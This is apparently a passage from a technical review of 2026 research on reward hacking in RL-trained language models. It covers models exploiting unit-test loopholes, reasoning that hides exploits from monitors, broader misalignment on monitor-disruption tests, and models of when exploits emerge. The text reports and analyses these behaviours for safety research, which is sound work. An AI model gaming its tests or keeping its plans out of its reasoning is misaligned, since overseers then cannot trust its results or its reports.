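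The proposed mechanism is that strong conservatism lowers the policy's entropy, which confines its answers to a narrow region where the reward models disagree, and optimization then exploits that disagreement. The measurements support only the last part of this explanation. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But entropy after DPO was nearly identical in all three policies, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative one gained a little entropy during reinforcement learning. The proof in the paper's appendix also has entropy rising with β, which is the opposite of the claim it is meant to support.

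The damage measure also has a serious problem. In the run with the lowest β, the difference fell as low as −3 million. The formula gives roughly that value if the first evaluation found no correct answers and a later one found 36% correct, because the code then divides by a constant of about 0.00000012. In that case, any evaluation with a correct answer would count as zero damage, and the least conservative run would look safe only because of the arithmetic.

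The design also doesn't separate the effects of conservatism in the two stages, because the coefficient of the KL penalty during reinforcement learning was proportional to the DPO β. With only three runs, the totals would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues call for testing more values of β and other model families. Their result is a reason to test the usual assumption that a conservative start is safer, but it is weak evidence against that assumption.

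### Penalties for newly found exploits

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that penalizes specific undesirable behaviors as they appear, rather than every departure from a reference model. Every five training steps, Dynalize gives a large language model 32 recent answers and their reward scores. That model looks for undesirable behavior that the reward model seems to reward, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller judge model checks every training answer against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. Dynalize removes a penalty when sampled answers no longer trigger it.

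The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counseling and creative writing. They measured quality with outside benchmarks.

| | Counseling, best checkpoint | Counseling, step 200 | Writing, best checkpoint | Writing, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while both benchmark scores peaked and then declined. Dynalize ended with lower reward-model scores but better benchmark results. Its best checkpoints also beat the best ones from training with the reward model alone, so early stopping could not have matched it. GLM 5.2, the main counseling judge, also proposed the penalties, which could have favored Dynalize. When Kimi K3 judged the conversations instead, Dynalize still scored higher at the end,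 4.06 to 3.54.

Many of the exploits were small habits. Under the reward model alone, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic". Over 90% of the counseling replies showed at least one of the habits Dynalize identified. Habits also appeared in the policy's reasoning, even though the reward model didn't score it. The share of reasoning traces for stories that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

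A KL penalty only weakly discourages habits like these. Suppose the reference starts 1% of its replies with "Okay" and the policy starts 60% that way. The log-ratio for that opening is ln 60, or about 4.1, so a penalty with β = 0.05 takes about 0.2 off the reward of each such reply. It takes the same amount off for any other opening that has become 60 times as likely, including a better one. Raising β enough to remove the habit would hold back useful changes just as strongly. Dynalize avoids that tradeoff, but unlike a KL penalty, it has no effect on exploits that nobody has described.

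Baldo and colleagues trained both versions with a loss that included a default KL regularizer from the Kimi K2.5 recipe. They did not run a fixed-reference KL penalty for comparison, so the experiment shows what naming exploits can add to an existing setup, but not how naming them compares with a well-tuned penalty.

They also tried to repair the counseling reward model. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the rejected answer showed one of the discovered habits, added them to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the model. Its accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy against it, reward again rose while benchmark scores peaked and then fell, but most of the policy's exploits were new.

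The formula of Gao and colleagues suggests that retraining postpones over-optimization without ending it. They considered a run that replaces the reward model k times at equal distances, and assumed that a and b stay the same throughout. The gold score then becomes

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

which peaks k times as far from the start and k times as high, and still falls afterward. They expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

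Dynalize usually can't detect an exploit until it is fairly common. Its sample of 32 answers contains two for each of 16 prompts, and the proposing model must find a habit under at least two of those prompts. If a habit appears in 1% of answers, regardless of the prompt, a sample meets that condition only about 4% of the time. If it appears in 10% of answers, a sample does so about 84% of the time. The "Okay" habit grew just as it had without Dynalize until a penalty for it was added to the list.

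## Coding experiments in which exploits survive the penalty and the reasoning changes

Reward models and judges give partial credit, so an exploit must outscore honest answers that already do fairly well. On hard programming problems scored by unit tests, honest attempts almost always fail, so an exploit that passes the tests outscores nearly all of them. Two studies from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the KL penalty in that setting. The policies usually learned to exploit the tests with or without a penalty, but those trained with one tended to leave the exploit out of their written reasoning.

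### Hard problems with known loopholes

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) set out to reproduce a result from the AI company Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The AISI team repeated the experiment with two families of open models. They used Olmo 3, whose developers publish the whole training process, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion.

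The policies wrote programs for competition problems. The researchers left three loopholes in the testing setup, each of which allowed a program to be counted as passing without solving the problem. They also filtered out the easier problems, so that the policies solved fewer than 2% of the rest without using a loophole. In the main setting, the system prompt described the loopholes in plain English and told the policy not to use them. An answer earned 1 point for putting its reasoning inside the required tags, and 4 more if it also passed the tests.

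Training followed the DAPO recipe with a KL penalty added back, at β = 0, 0.005 or 0.02. In theory, none of these penalties is nearly strong enough to prevent the exploits. If the code divides rewards by their standard deviation, as DAPO does, the effective coefficient at β = 0.02 is at most 0.04 points per nat, reached when half of a group passes. The 4 points for passing therefore offset at least 100 nats of divergence, while always using an exploit that the starting policy uses once in a million attempts adds only 13.8 nats. A policy given a description of the loopholes probably starts out using them much more often than that.

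### Exploits with and without the penalty

All four models learned to exploit the tests at most values of β. In a separate sweep with the larger Olmo model, Golechha and colleagues raised β as high as 0.1 and varied how the prompt described the loopholes. Lower values of β led to exploits sooner and more consistently. The two-outcome model also predicts that raising β delays exploits, though only slightly at β = 0.02 or below.

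The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model at β = 0.02 with six versions of the system prompt, including one that described hacking as misaligned and one that requested it. The model learned to exploit the tests under all six prompts, and did so soonest under the one that requested hacking.

When the prompt described the loopholes, the 7-billion-parameter model failed to learn the exploits at β = 0, although that setting should have made them easiest to learn. The researchers confirmed the failure to a reader whose own runs had reached 100% exploitation after 300 steps. Yet a caption in their appendix describes similar hacking rates for this model at β = 0 and β = 0.02. A single run can evidently miss an exploit for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

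Whether the policy tried the exploits at all seems to have mattered more. In another setting, the researchers removed the descriptions of the loopholes from the prompt and instead fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about them. They then trained each model twice with β = 0. Both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When a configuration mistake put the descriptions back into the prompt, all four models learned to exploit the tests.

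The training code skipped groups in which every sample received the same reward, so the penalty did not act on a problem once all its samples exploited the tests. The experiments therefore show that these penalties did not stop exploits from taking over, but they do not show whether a penalty that kept acting on those groups could have reversed the takeover.

### Collapse and relearning

In several long runs, reward collapsed to almost zero after the policy had learned to exploit the tests. With further training, the policy learned the exploits again, more robustly. The clearest example is the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on APPS, an easier set of programming problems. In one run of the main experiment, the same model learned to exploit the tests and then lost the behavior.

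Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this and don't know whether it is just a quirk of reinforcement learning. A reader compared it to grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples starts to generalize much later. The KL penalty seems an unlikely cause. If it had pulled the policy back to honest attempts, the policy would still have earned the point for correct formatting. So if the plotted reward includes that point, a value near zero suggests that the outputs had broken down. Whatever the cause, exploits may return after a late fall.

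### Honest-looking reasoning before an exploit

The policies wrote out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before the code. Developers can have another model check such reasoning for signs of cheating, but the check works only if the reasoning matches what the policy then does. Golechha and colleagues call reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't match, most importantly when the policy uses an exploit it never mentioned.

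At β = 0, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model tended to discuss the exploit before using it. At β = 0.02, it more often worked through the problem as if to solve it, then submitted code that exploited the tests. The smaller Olmo model showed the same contrast, even though its system prompt stressed that its reasoning had to be faithful to its output. These first comparisons used only two pairs of runs, and the researchers declined to claim that the penalty was the cause.

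Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up in June 2026 with *Preliminary investigation*. They trained the larger Olmo model with and without the penalty on three random seeds, holding everything else constant. A language model that monitored the reasoning found more unfaithfulness with the penalty in all three. They also ran one seed of Qwen-2.5-32b. Its reasoning was often unfaithful even without the penalty, and the rate rose to nearly 100% with it. They suspect that Qwen's rate was high without the penalty because its developers had fine-tuned it on correct reasoning for similar problems.

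The GPT-OSS models are harder to classify. They learned to write two consecutive pieces of reasoning and described the exploit in one of them. The researchers attribute this to OpenAI's earlier post-training.

A weakness of the first study is that many of its plots rely on a keyword search. As a reader pointed out, the search counts a policy that mentions an exploit only to reject it, and it can miss the mismatch when a policy exploits the tests after normal-looking reasoning. The researchers replied that they use language-model monitors for the important runs, including those behind the main comparison. They did not mention any checks against human labels, which the reader had also asked about.

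### How a weak penalty can change the reasoning

At β = 0.02, the KL term made up only about 2–3% of the loss. Golechha and colleagues' explanation for its large effect starts from the fact that the reward for passing depends only on the code. If a policy can write the exploit without first planning it in words, it gets the same reward whether its reasoning describes the exploit openly or looks honest. The reward then preserves the exploit but not the reasoning about it. The penalty pulls the reasoning back toward the reference policy's, which usually discusses the problem and not how to cheat. Even a small penalty can change the reasoning this way if nothing consistently opposes it.

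The AISI researchers describe the KL penalty as an implicit reward on the reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed that rewarding the reasoning makes it misleading when the text that earns this reward cannot also describe how the policy earns its outcome reward. The AISI result suggests that reasoning can become misleading in this way even if developers never score its content.

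The divergence splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL for the reasoning + average KL for the code, given the reasoning

A policy that uses an exploit can therefore incur the KL penalty mainly on its reasoning, by writing unusual reasoning that makes the code unsurprising, or mainly on its code, by writing ordinary reasoning followed by surprising code. A reader of the second study suggested that the policies learned whichever option incurred the smaller penalty. The measurements are consistent with this, since policies with unfaithful reasoning had a much lower divergence on their reasoning tokens than one trained to reason faithfully.

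Whether open or unannounced exploits incur a smaller KL penalty depends on how the code applies it. In an invented example, the reference policy openly plans an exploit in 1% of its answers and carries it out in half of those. In the other answers, where its reasoning is ordinary, it uses the exploit 0.1% of the time. Open exploits therefore make up 0.5% of all its answers and unannounced ones about 0.1%. Both earn the same reward, so a penalty on whole answers preserves their ratio at any β, and about 83% of the trained policy's exploits would be open.

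A penalty computed token by token in the loss gives a very different result because it doesn't penalize the reasoning for the surprising code that follows. Once the policy exploits the tests equally reliably after either kind of reasoning, only the penalty on the reasoning itself affects which kind the policy produces. That penalty returns open planning to its original 1%, so 99% of exploits are unannounced. GRPO normally applies the penalty this way. Golechha and colleagues did not compare the two placements, so this part of the explanation is untested.

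Two papers on other problems describe a related imbalance. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), which is about how models learn to correct themselves, separates short decisions from the long stretches of text between them. Because the penalty adds up over tokens, a stretch of 100 to 500 tokens can incur about a hundred times as much penalty as a one-token decision. The comparison with exploits isn't exact, though, because a model may need only one unusual sentence to admit to an exploit. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds an imbalance in the reward's effect instead, in training that rewards agreement with the majority answer. A policy can earn more of this reward by making common answers more likely, without improving the reasoning before them, and some policies ended up giving the same final answer across entire batches.

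There is also some evidence that a KL penalty can reverse individual token choices during training. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers longer than those it had seen. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to depart from its earlier behavior. With an ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often returned to its initial level. However, their coefficient was 5, which is 250 times the AISI value, and the model needed the right choices at these tokens to earn the reward.

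### Hidden exploits without a penalty

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve the penalty. A model may learn to find the answer without writing out any reasoning. Explicit reasoning then no longer correlates with reward, so nothing in training keeps it consistent, and the policy retains whatever mix of reasoning styles it has when training converges.

This could explain why Qwen's reasoning was already often unfaithful at β = 0. It could also explain why, in the first AISI study, the larger Olmo model exploited the tests without mentioning the exploits when it had both the synthetic documents and the descriptions in its prompt. That pipeline set β to zero, so the result suggests that hidden exploits don't require the penalty, though it relies on the keyword search.

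A reader tested whether the policy needed its reasoning by deleting it from the outputs of one of the AISI checkpoints and letting the policy continue. All 20 samples still exploited the tests, but the policy failed badly at the programming problem itself, so the reasoning had helped with honest work but not with the exploit. Both accounts predict this result, but one predicts that the useless words drift, while the other predicts a return to the reference policy's habits. The three paired Olmo runs suggest that the penalty plays a role, at least for that model.

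The closest independent comparison is Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from Moonshot AI, on a wider range of exploitable coding tasks. They used no KL penalty and did not tell the models about the exploits in advance. GPT-OSS usually thought about solving the problem, wrote something like "let's cheat", and then planned the exploit at length. They never saw Kimi announce that it was going to cheat, although it sometimes carried out multi-step exploits. Dropping the penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will reason openly about cheating, and the model's earlier training may matter as much as the penalty.

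### Attempts to keep the reasoning open

When Golechha and colleagues applied the penalty only to the code, unfaithful reasoning became about half as common. This supports their explanation that penalizing the reasoning makes it unfaithful, but it doesn't explain the unfaithful reasoning that remained, because the reasoning tokens were then as free from the penalty as in a run with β = 0. The penalty on the code may still have affected the reasoning through shared parameters.

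They also kept the full KL penalty and subtracted 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning, compared with the 4 points for passing the tests. The reasoning became faithful, so a fairly small change in reward was enough to overcome the KL penalty, as one would expect if the words about the exploit otherwise had no effect on reward. But the same judge scored faithfulness during training and measured it afterward, so a policy that had learned to satisfy the judge would look faithful whether it was or not. The researchers also raise the risk of over-optimization.

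Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that carries information about the output, without using a monitor in training. Reasoning carries this information when the output is more probable after it than after the other reasoning sampled for the same prompt. A separate penalty limits how far the output may depart from what the reference policy would have written after the same reasoning. This penalty uses a different measure of divergence, χ², and applies only to the output tokens. It is meant to discourage the policy from giving familiar reasoning a new, private meaning.

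They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy that had learned to pass visible tests with faulty code while hiding this from a monitor.

| Training after the policy learned to hide | Exploits detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative reasoning, no limit on outputs | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for informative reasoning, with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% |

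Longer reasoning explains little of the gain, since rewarding length alone raised detection only to 3.9%. A divergence penalty can apparently help monitoring if it does not constrain the reasoning, although the monitor still missed more than 60% of exploits. Anwar and colleagues also note that earlier attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy directly brought limited and inconsistent gains.

### Open reasoning and broader misalignment

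In the second AISI study, policies that reasoned openly about their exploits misbehaved significantly more often on tests unrelated to their training. In the first study, most of the misbehavior came from two such tests, one about disrupting a monitor and one about framing a colleague. The rate was high both without a KL penalty and with the penalty plus the reward for faithfulness, so the misbehavior seems to be associated with open reasoning rather than the missing penalty. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a policy that reasons its way to an exploit internalizes the misbehavior more deeply than one that has merely memorized a trick.

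The difference could also come from the misalignment evaluations, since a policy that has learned to keep its plans out of its reasoning may show less of its misalignment to an evaluator, as the researchers acknowledge. The earlier results for the smaller Olmo model show no such difference, with average misalignment of 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02, but this comparison is of little use if the run at β = 0 never learned to exploit the coding tests. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment beyond reward hacking in either of their models, including the one that reasoned openly about its exploits, so such reasoning is not enough to cause broader misalignment.

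### Would this happen in production?

The AISI experiments used three loopholes that worked on every problem, so a policy could memorize them. Golechha and colleagues expect different results when a policy has to reason to find an exploit.

| Can the policy find the exploit without written reasoning? | KL penalty | Expected reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No | With or without | Describes the exploit |
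| Yes | With | Describes honest work |
| Yes | Without | Describes the exploit by default, but can drift |

Their training runs tested only exploits that were easy to find, so the first row remains a prediction. In that case, the reward should preserve the written reasoning because the exploit depends on it. The range of exploits that require written reasoning may be shrinking. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini several environments with known exploits and had them look for the exploits without reasoning, and the models almost always succeeded. This test measured capability, and safety training would usually keep the models from looking for exploits unprompted.

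Golechha and colleagues are unsure how much their finding matters for commercial models, because leading companies don't disclose whether they use a KL penalty. Even without one, distillation of the kind used to train DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 can put similar pressure on the reasoning tokens. They argue that a company that claims not to optimize its models' reasoning should also disclose any such implicit pressure.

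## When exploits appear during a training run

A policy can learn an exploit while its reward is still climbing or after the reward has leveled off. Several studies of coding tasks counted exploits step by step, and in most of them exploits rose sharply within the first 25 to 100 steps of runs that lasted hundreds. None of these studies reports an entropy coefficient or compares the timing at different values of the KL coefficient β, so they are weak evidence about how either regularizer affects when exploits appear.

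### Early takeovers

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (*Countdown-Code*, 2026) gave models a number puzzle and the code that checks the answer. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The researchers also ran an exact check of the solution that was not used in training, so they could count exploits without a judge. They report neither β nor an entropy coefficient.

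Two of eight models trained directly with GRPO learned to exploit the check. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions were exploits, because the filter kept everything that passed the check. The fine-tuned models still almost never exploited the check when reinforcement learning began, but exploits were spreading within 100 steps, and in two of the larger models they reached 80–90% of outputs during training. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero despite the same fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the exploits from the most susceptible model's fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, exploits stayed near zero for the whole run.

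A further experiment used three smaller models and a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. The exploit rate rose sharply in the 5% runs later than in the others. In Llama-3.2-3B, all three shares eventually led to about 80% exploits, so the share affected only the timing. In the two Qwen models, the 5% runs also leveled off at a lower rate. A KL penalty could produce that gap, since the optimal policy under the penalty depends on how common the exploit was at the start, but β is not known, so this is only one possible explanation.

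For two models, exploits increased sharply as true reward leveled off, and for two others true reward fell. The proxy reward kept climbing, so developers would not have seen a plateau. It is also unclear whether the leveling off led to the exploits or the reverse, since exploits that replace honest attempts can make true reward stall.

In the coding environment from *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a loophole lets Qwen3-4B replace the function that tests its code. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of answers. In every observed run without countermeasures, exploits outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 of 200 steps. The write-up gives the learning rate and batch size but neither the KL coefficient β nor an entropy coefficient.

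When exploits take over like this, average reward rises noticeably. A failed honest attempt earned 0.5 points for its format and a successful exploit earned 3.5, so if exploits replace failed attempts in half of all outputs, average reward rises by 1.5 points.

Later in some of the same runs, exploits spread without raising the reward, as in the earlier coding example. At first, many answers replaced the tests and also solved the problem. Toward the end of training, wrong answers that replaced the tests took their place. Both kinds earn the full 3.5 points, so once an answer replaces the tests, solving the problem adds no reward. A KL penalty might slow the loss of correct solutions if the reference policy favored them, but the runs did not test that.

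### Failed exploits, honest attempts, then successful exploits

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems with a similar loophole. They used β = 0.001 and do not report an entropy coefficient. Both models went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds.

From the first step, a large share of outputs included attempts to replace the tests. Most of these attempts failed because the replacement tests still contained real checks that the model's code did not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, most outputs were genuine attempts to solve the problems, but few succeeded. From about step 25, the policy again replaced the tests, now with versions that always passed, and such outputs dominated the rest of the 200 steps.

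Between steps 10 and 25, the reward appears to level off, but the policy is failing and most of the available reward is still unearned. Anyone who stopped watching at step 20 would have concluded that the policy had stopped using exploits.

The researchers attribute the return of exploits to a lack of reward from honest solutions, and two experiments support this explanation. In the first, which used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to exploits, while Llama solved fewer problems and did return to them. In the second, the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, with caps ranging from 50 down to 10 of the 256 outputs per step. Exploits took over sooner when the cap was lower.

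They also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing output looks like, which made the later exploits better. A simpler explanation that fits equally well is that the always-passing version may have been present at a low rate from the start and grown while the failing version died out. A version that began at 0.1% of outputs and gained 0.28 in log-odds per step would reach half of outputs by step 25. Counting the two versions separately from the first step would show which explanation is right.

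### What moved the onset in 325 runs

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of exploits before a run begins. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of sampled outputs are exploits. Their data cover 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with one of two loopholes. The runs follow 33 recipes, which differ in the starting model, the order of the prompts and settings such as the learning rate. β was 0.001 by default and 0.01 in some runs.

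A model that exploited more often before training could take much longer to reach an exploit rate of one half, so the starting rate did not determine the onset. With the same starting model, the onset varied with the order of the prompts, the number of outputs per prompt and the learning rate. It also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Sampling more outputs per prompt could make exploits appear earlier. Putting easy problems first also led to an early onset, possibly because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where there were few honest solutions to reinforce instead of exploits.

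Their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and any other output for each prompt. At every step, it draws outputs from these probabilities, computes their group advantages and shifts the log-odds on all prompts, using strengths of influence fitted to real runs. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the median onset for eight recipes with the larger one, with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict onset in five others gave a larger error of 23.5%.

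Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, probably because no run of that recipe reached the threshold. The researchers count the last step as the onset in such cases. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, so the simulator is still more accurate.

The researchers then used the simulator to choose four prompt orders designed to delay exploits. In real training, the average onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders (one random and three based on simple rules), without a stronger penalty. Accuracy before the onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

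The simulator does not take a KL or entropy coefficient as input, and the researchers do not break down when exploits begin by β. They also count as exploits some outputs that may not change the reward, such as a correct solution submitted with weakened tests. Half of the outputs can therefore be exploits without half of the reward being fake.

| Study | When exploits became common | β | Entropy coefficient |
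|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Within 100 steps, after contaminated fine-tuning | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen3-4B environment | Steps 80 to 100 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wu and Tang | From about step 25 | 0.001 | Not reported |
| Deng and colleagues | Varies with the recipe | 0.001, sometimes 0.01 | Not reported |

### Selection models of rare behaviors

Population genetics describes how a rare gene spreads when it helps its carriers reproduce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to behaviors in reinforcement learning. Suppose a behavior's rewards are g standard deviations above those of the alternatives in its group. Its log-odds L then grow as

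dL/dt = κη · g

where κη is a single learning constant for the training recipe. The same reasoning gives a growth rate for average reward of κη times the standard deviation within groups, so reward levels off as the differences disappear. With the constant fitted to one run, the reward equation predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The behavior equation predicted whether a given misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. That is a prediction of direction, and it leaves the date of onset open. The equations have no KL or entropy term.

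The value of g depends on how well honest attempts do. For example, a group might have 16 outputs with 0-or-1 rewards, one of which is an exploit that passes.

| The other 15 outputs | g for the exploit |
|---|---|
| All fail | 4.1 |
| 7 pass honestly | 1.1 |
| 14 pass honestly | 0.28 |
| All pass honestly | 0 |

The same exploit grows about 15 times as fast on prompts where every honest attempt fails as on prompts where nearly all succeed. This fits the effect of capping honest reward in Wu and Tang's experiments, and it could explain why an easy-first order led to early exploits. It also makes exploits less likely to take over late in training, after reward has leveled off at a high value, provided the plateau reflects honest success on most prompts. Prompts that the policy never learns to solve remain open to exploits throughout the run.

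*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, builds a toy model of a related trait, reasoning about how to earn reward. It splits average reward in an environment into two parts:

average reward = p · a + (1 − p) · b

Here p is the probability of such reasoning, a is the average reward with it, and b is the average reward without it. The trait grows while a exceeds b. Both averages can rise to the same maximum, but a rises faster when the policy uses the reasoning more often, and b rises faster when it uses it less often. A rare trait therefore has to spread before b catches up with a, because selection for it then stops. Learning in one environment also carries over to others. In simulations, the rarer the trait was at the start, the more varied the environments had to be for it to prevail.

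The essay's model has no KL or entropy term. It follows training until nothing changes and treats the time scale as arbitrary, so it predicts which behavior wins but not when. Applied to exploits, the model suggests that a rare exploit has a limited window in which to spread. If honest skill improves quickly, the exploit may never become common, however long training continues. The model assumes that every output falls cleanly into one of two classes and that skill at one kind of reasoning doesn't help the other. The essay's author calls some of the model's assumptions unrealistic.

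Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more formal way to measure why traits become more common in training, by breaking the change in a trait's frequency into separate training pressures. According to the published summary, the work aims to explain these changes, not predict when they will happen. The summary does not mention KL penalties or entropy bonuses, but a KL penalty could in principle count as one more pressure, which would make its contribution measurable. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* focuses on a model's starting point and how reinforcement learning favors tendencies the model already has.

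Shared parameters complicate all of these models, because a reward on one prompt changes behavior on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a transformer small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. The transformer multiplied single digits, and the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each prompt. They varied how many of the 64 prompts had the same accepted wrong answer. They mostly trained without a KL penalty and report no entropy coefficient.

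Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted outputs on average. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, training cut this share to 2.5%, because training on every other prompt penalized that answer. When one wrong answer was accepted on all prompts, the share ended at 16.0%, and a larger learning rate pushed it far higher. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the difference.

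Under simplifying assumptions, the push from other prompts is proportional to

(share of the wrong answer's probability on prompts that accept it) − (average pass rate)

The share also weights prompts by how strongly they influence one another. As training raises the pass rate, the difference can change from positive to negative, so an exploit that works on some prompts can grow early and shrink later, the reverse of a late onset. For an exploit that works on every prompt, the difference never becomes negative, but it shrinks as the pass rate nears 1. Li and colleagues caution that other effects are about as large as this one, so the expression indicates at most a direction.

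They also varied the KL coefficient β, up to 0.3. When each exploit was a wrong answer that earned reward on only one prompt, the strongest penalty brought the share of wrong answers back to its starting level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training had been removing these exploits on its own, and the penalty preserved them. The researchers measured only the final result, so this sweep does not show when the change happened.

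### Slow growth, late discovery or delay by a regularizer

An exploit that shows up late in training has at least three possible explanations. It may have been in the samples from the start but taken many steps to become common, the policy may not have sampled it until late, or a KL penalty may have delayed its spread. A plot of the exploit rate alone is rarely enough to distinguish these explanations.

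The first two depend differently on p0, the exploit's probability under the starting policy. If each step samples B outputs, the exploit first appears after an average of 1/(B · p0) steps. If its log-odds then rise by s per step, it reaches half of outputs after about ln(1/p0)/s more steps. The table uses B = 256, as in the Qwen3-4B runs, and s = 0.07.

| Starting probability | Average wait for the first sample | Growth to half of outputs |
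|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 4 steps | 99 steps |
| One in ten thousand | 39 steps | 132 steps |
| One in a hundred thousand | 391 steps | 164 steps |
| One in a million | 3,906 steps | 197 steps |

Growth takes up almost all of the time for fairly common exploits, while waiting for a first sample takes up almost all of it for very rare ones. In practice the two overlap, because one sampled exploit may change the policy very little, and a rare exploit's early growth then depends on further samples that also take time to appear.

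Slow growth is the better explanation for the Qwen3-4B environment. At a starting rate of 0.09%, the policy would attempt the exploit about once every four steps, so waiting for a first attempt can't explain a delay of 80 steps unless successful attempts were much rarer than attempts overall. The timing was also similar across runs. Likewise, the rebound pattern appeared at about the same steps with all five seeds.

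For most of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained, the obstacle seems to have been finding the exploit. Six of the eight did not use it until they had been fine-tuned on examples, and several then took it up quickly. Without those examples, their runs might have looked safe for as long as the researchers could practically continue them. The AISI runs also suggest that discovery was the obstacle, because whether GPT-OSS models exploited the tests depended on whether they were given a description of the loopholes.

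The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues suggest that slow growth and late discovery both contribute. A lower learning rate delayed exploits, as slow growth predicts. Sampling more outputs per prompt could make exploits appear earlier, as late discovery predicts, but this comparison is confounded. Going from 16 to 64 outputs per prompt quadruples the chance of sampling the exploit, but it also doubles the average update toward the exploit, because GRPO gives a lone success a larger advantage in a larger group.

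The spread between repeated runs is more informative. Waiting times for a rare event have a standard deviation about equal to their mean. If onset depended only on waiting for such an event, the medians of two sets of five runs would differ by more than half on average, but in these data they differed by about a quarter. Chance evidently matters, but most of the delay seems to be growth. Runs without an onset were counted as reaching it on the last step, which may make the spread look smaller than it was.

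Of the three explanations, delay by a KL penalty has the least support, because the penalties in these studies were far too weak. With a gap of 3 points between exploits and failed attempts, the standard deviation within a group is at most 1.5, so at β = 0.001 the penalty subtracts at most 0.0015 points per nat. Holding an exploit that starts at 0.09% to half of outputs would take about 0.43 points per nat, nearly 300 times as much. Even at β = 0.01, the penalty would need to be almost 30 times stronger. As in the earlier two-outcome calculations, only a penalty close to the threshold delays an exploit for long. The best evidence that a penalty changes timing is still the AISI sweep up to β = 0.1, in which lower values led to exploits sooner. The exploits that AISI's policies lost and relearned fit none of the three explanations well.

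Measures other than regularizers can also delay exploits. In the Qwen3-4B environment, researchers subtracted the 3 points for passing whenever a monitor flagged an exploit. With a perfect monitor, exploits stayed near zero and coding performance did not suffer. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, an average exploit still earned 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 3.5 = 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for a failed attempt. The penalty had therefore cut the exploit's advantage from 3 points to 0.3 but not eliminated it. In one run with this monitor, exploits reached about 20% of outputs around step 100 and then kept growing. Discarding flagged outputs instead of penalizing them worked less well because the exploits the monitor missed then made up a larger part of each update.

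### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different response when researchers change one setting and leave everything else alone.

| Change | If growth is slow | If discovery is late | If a KL penalty delays the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the learning rate | Onset takes about twice as long | Wait for the first sample hardly changes | Onset takes about twice as long |
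| Sample four times as many prompts per step, with the same group size | Little change | Wait falls to about a quarter | Little change |
| Repeat with new random seeds | Similar dates | Widely scattered dates | Similar dates, unless β is near the threshold |
| Set β to zero | Little change | Little change | Much earlier onset |

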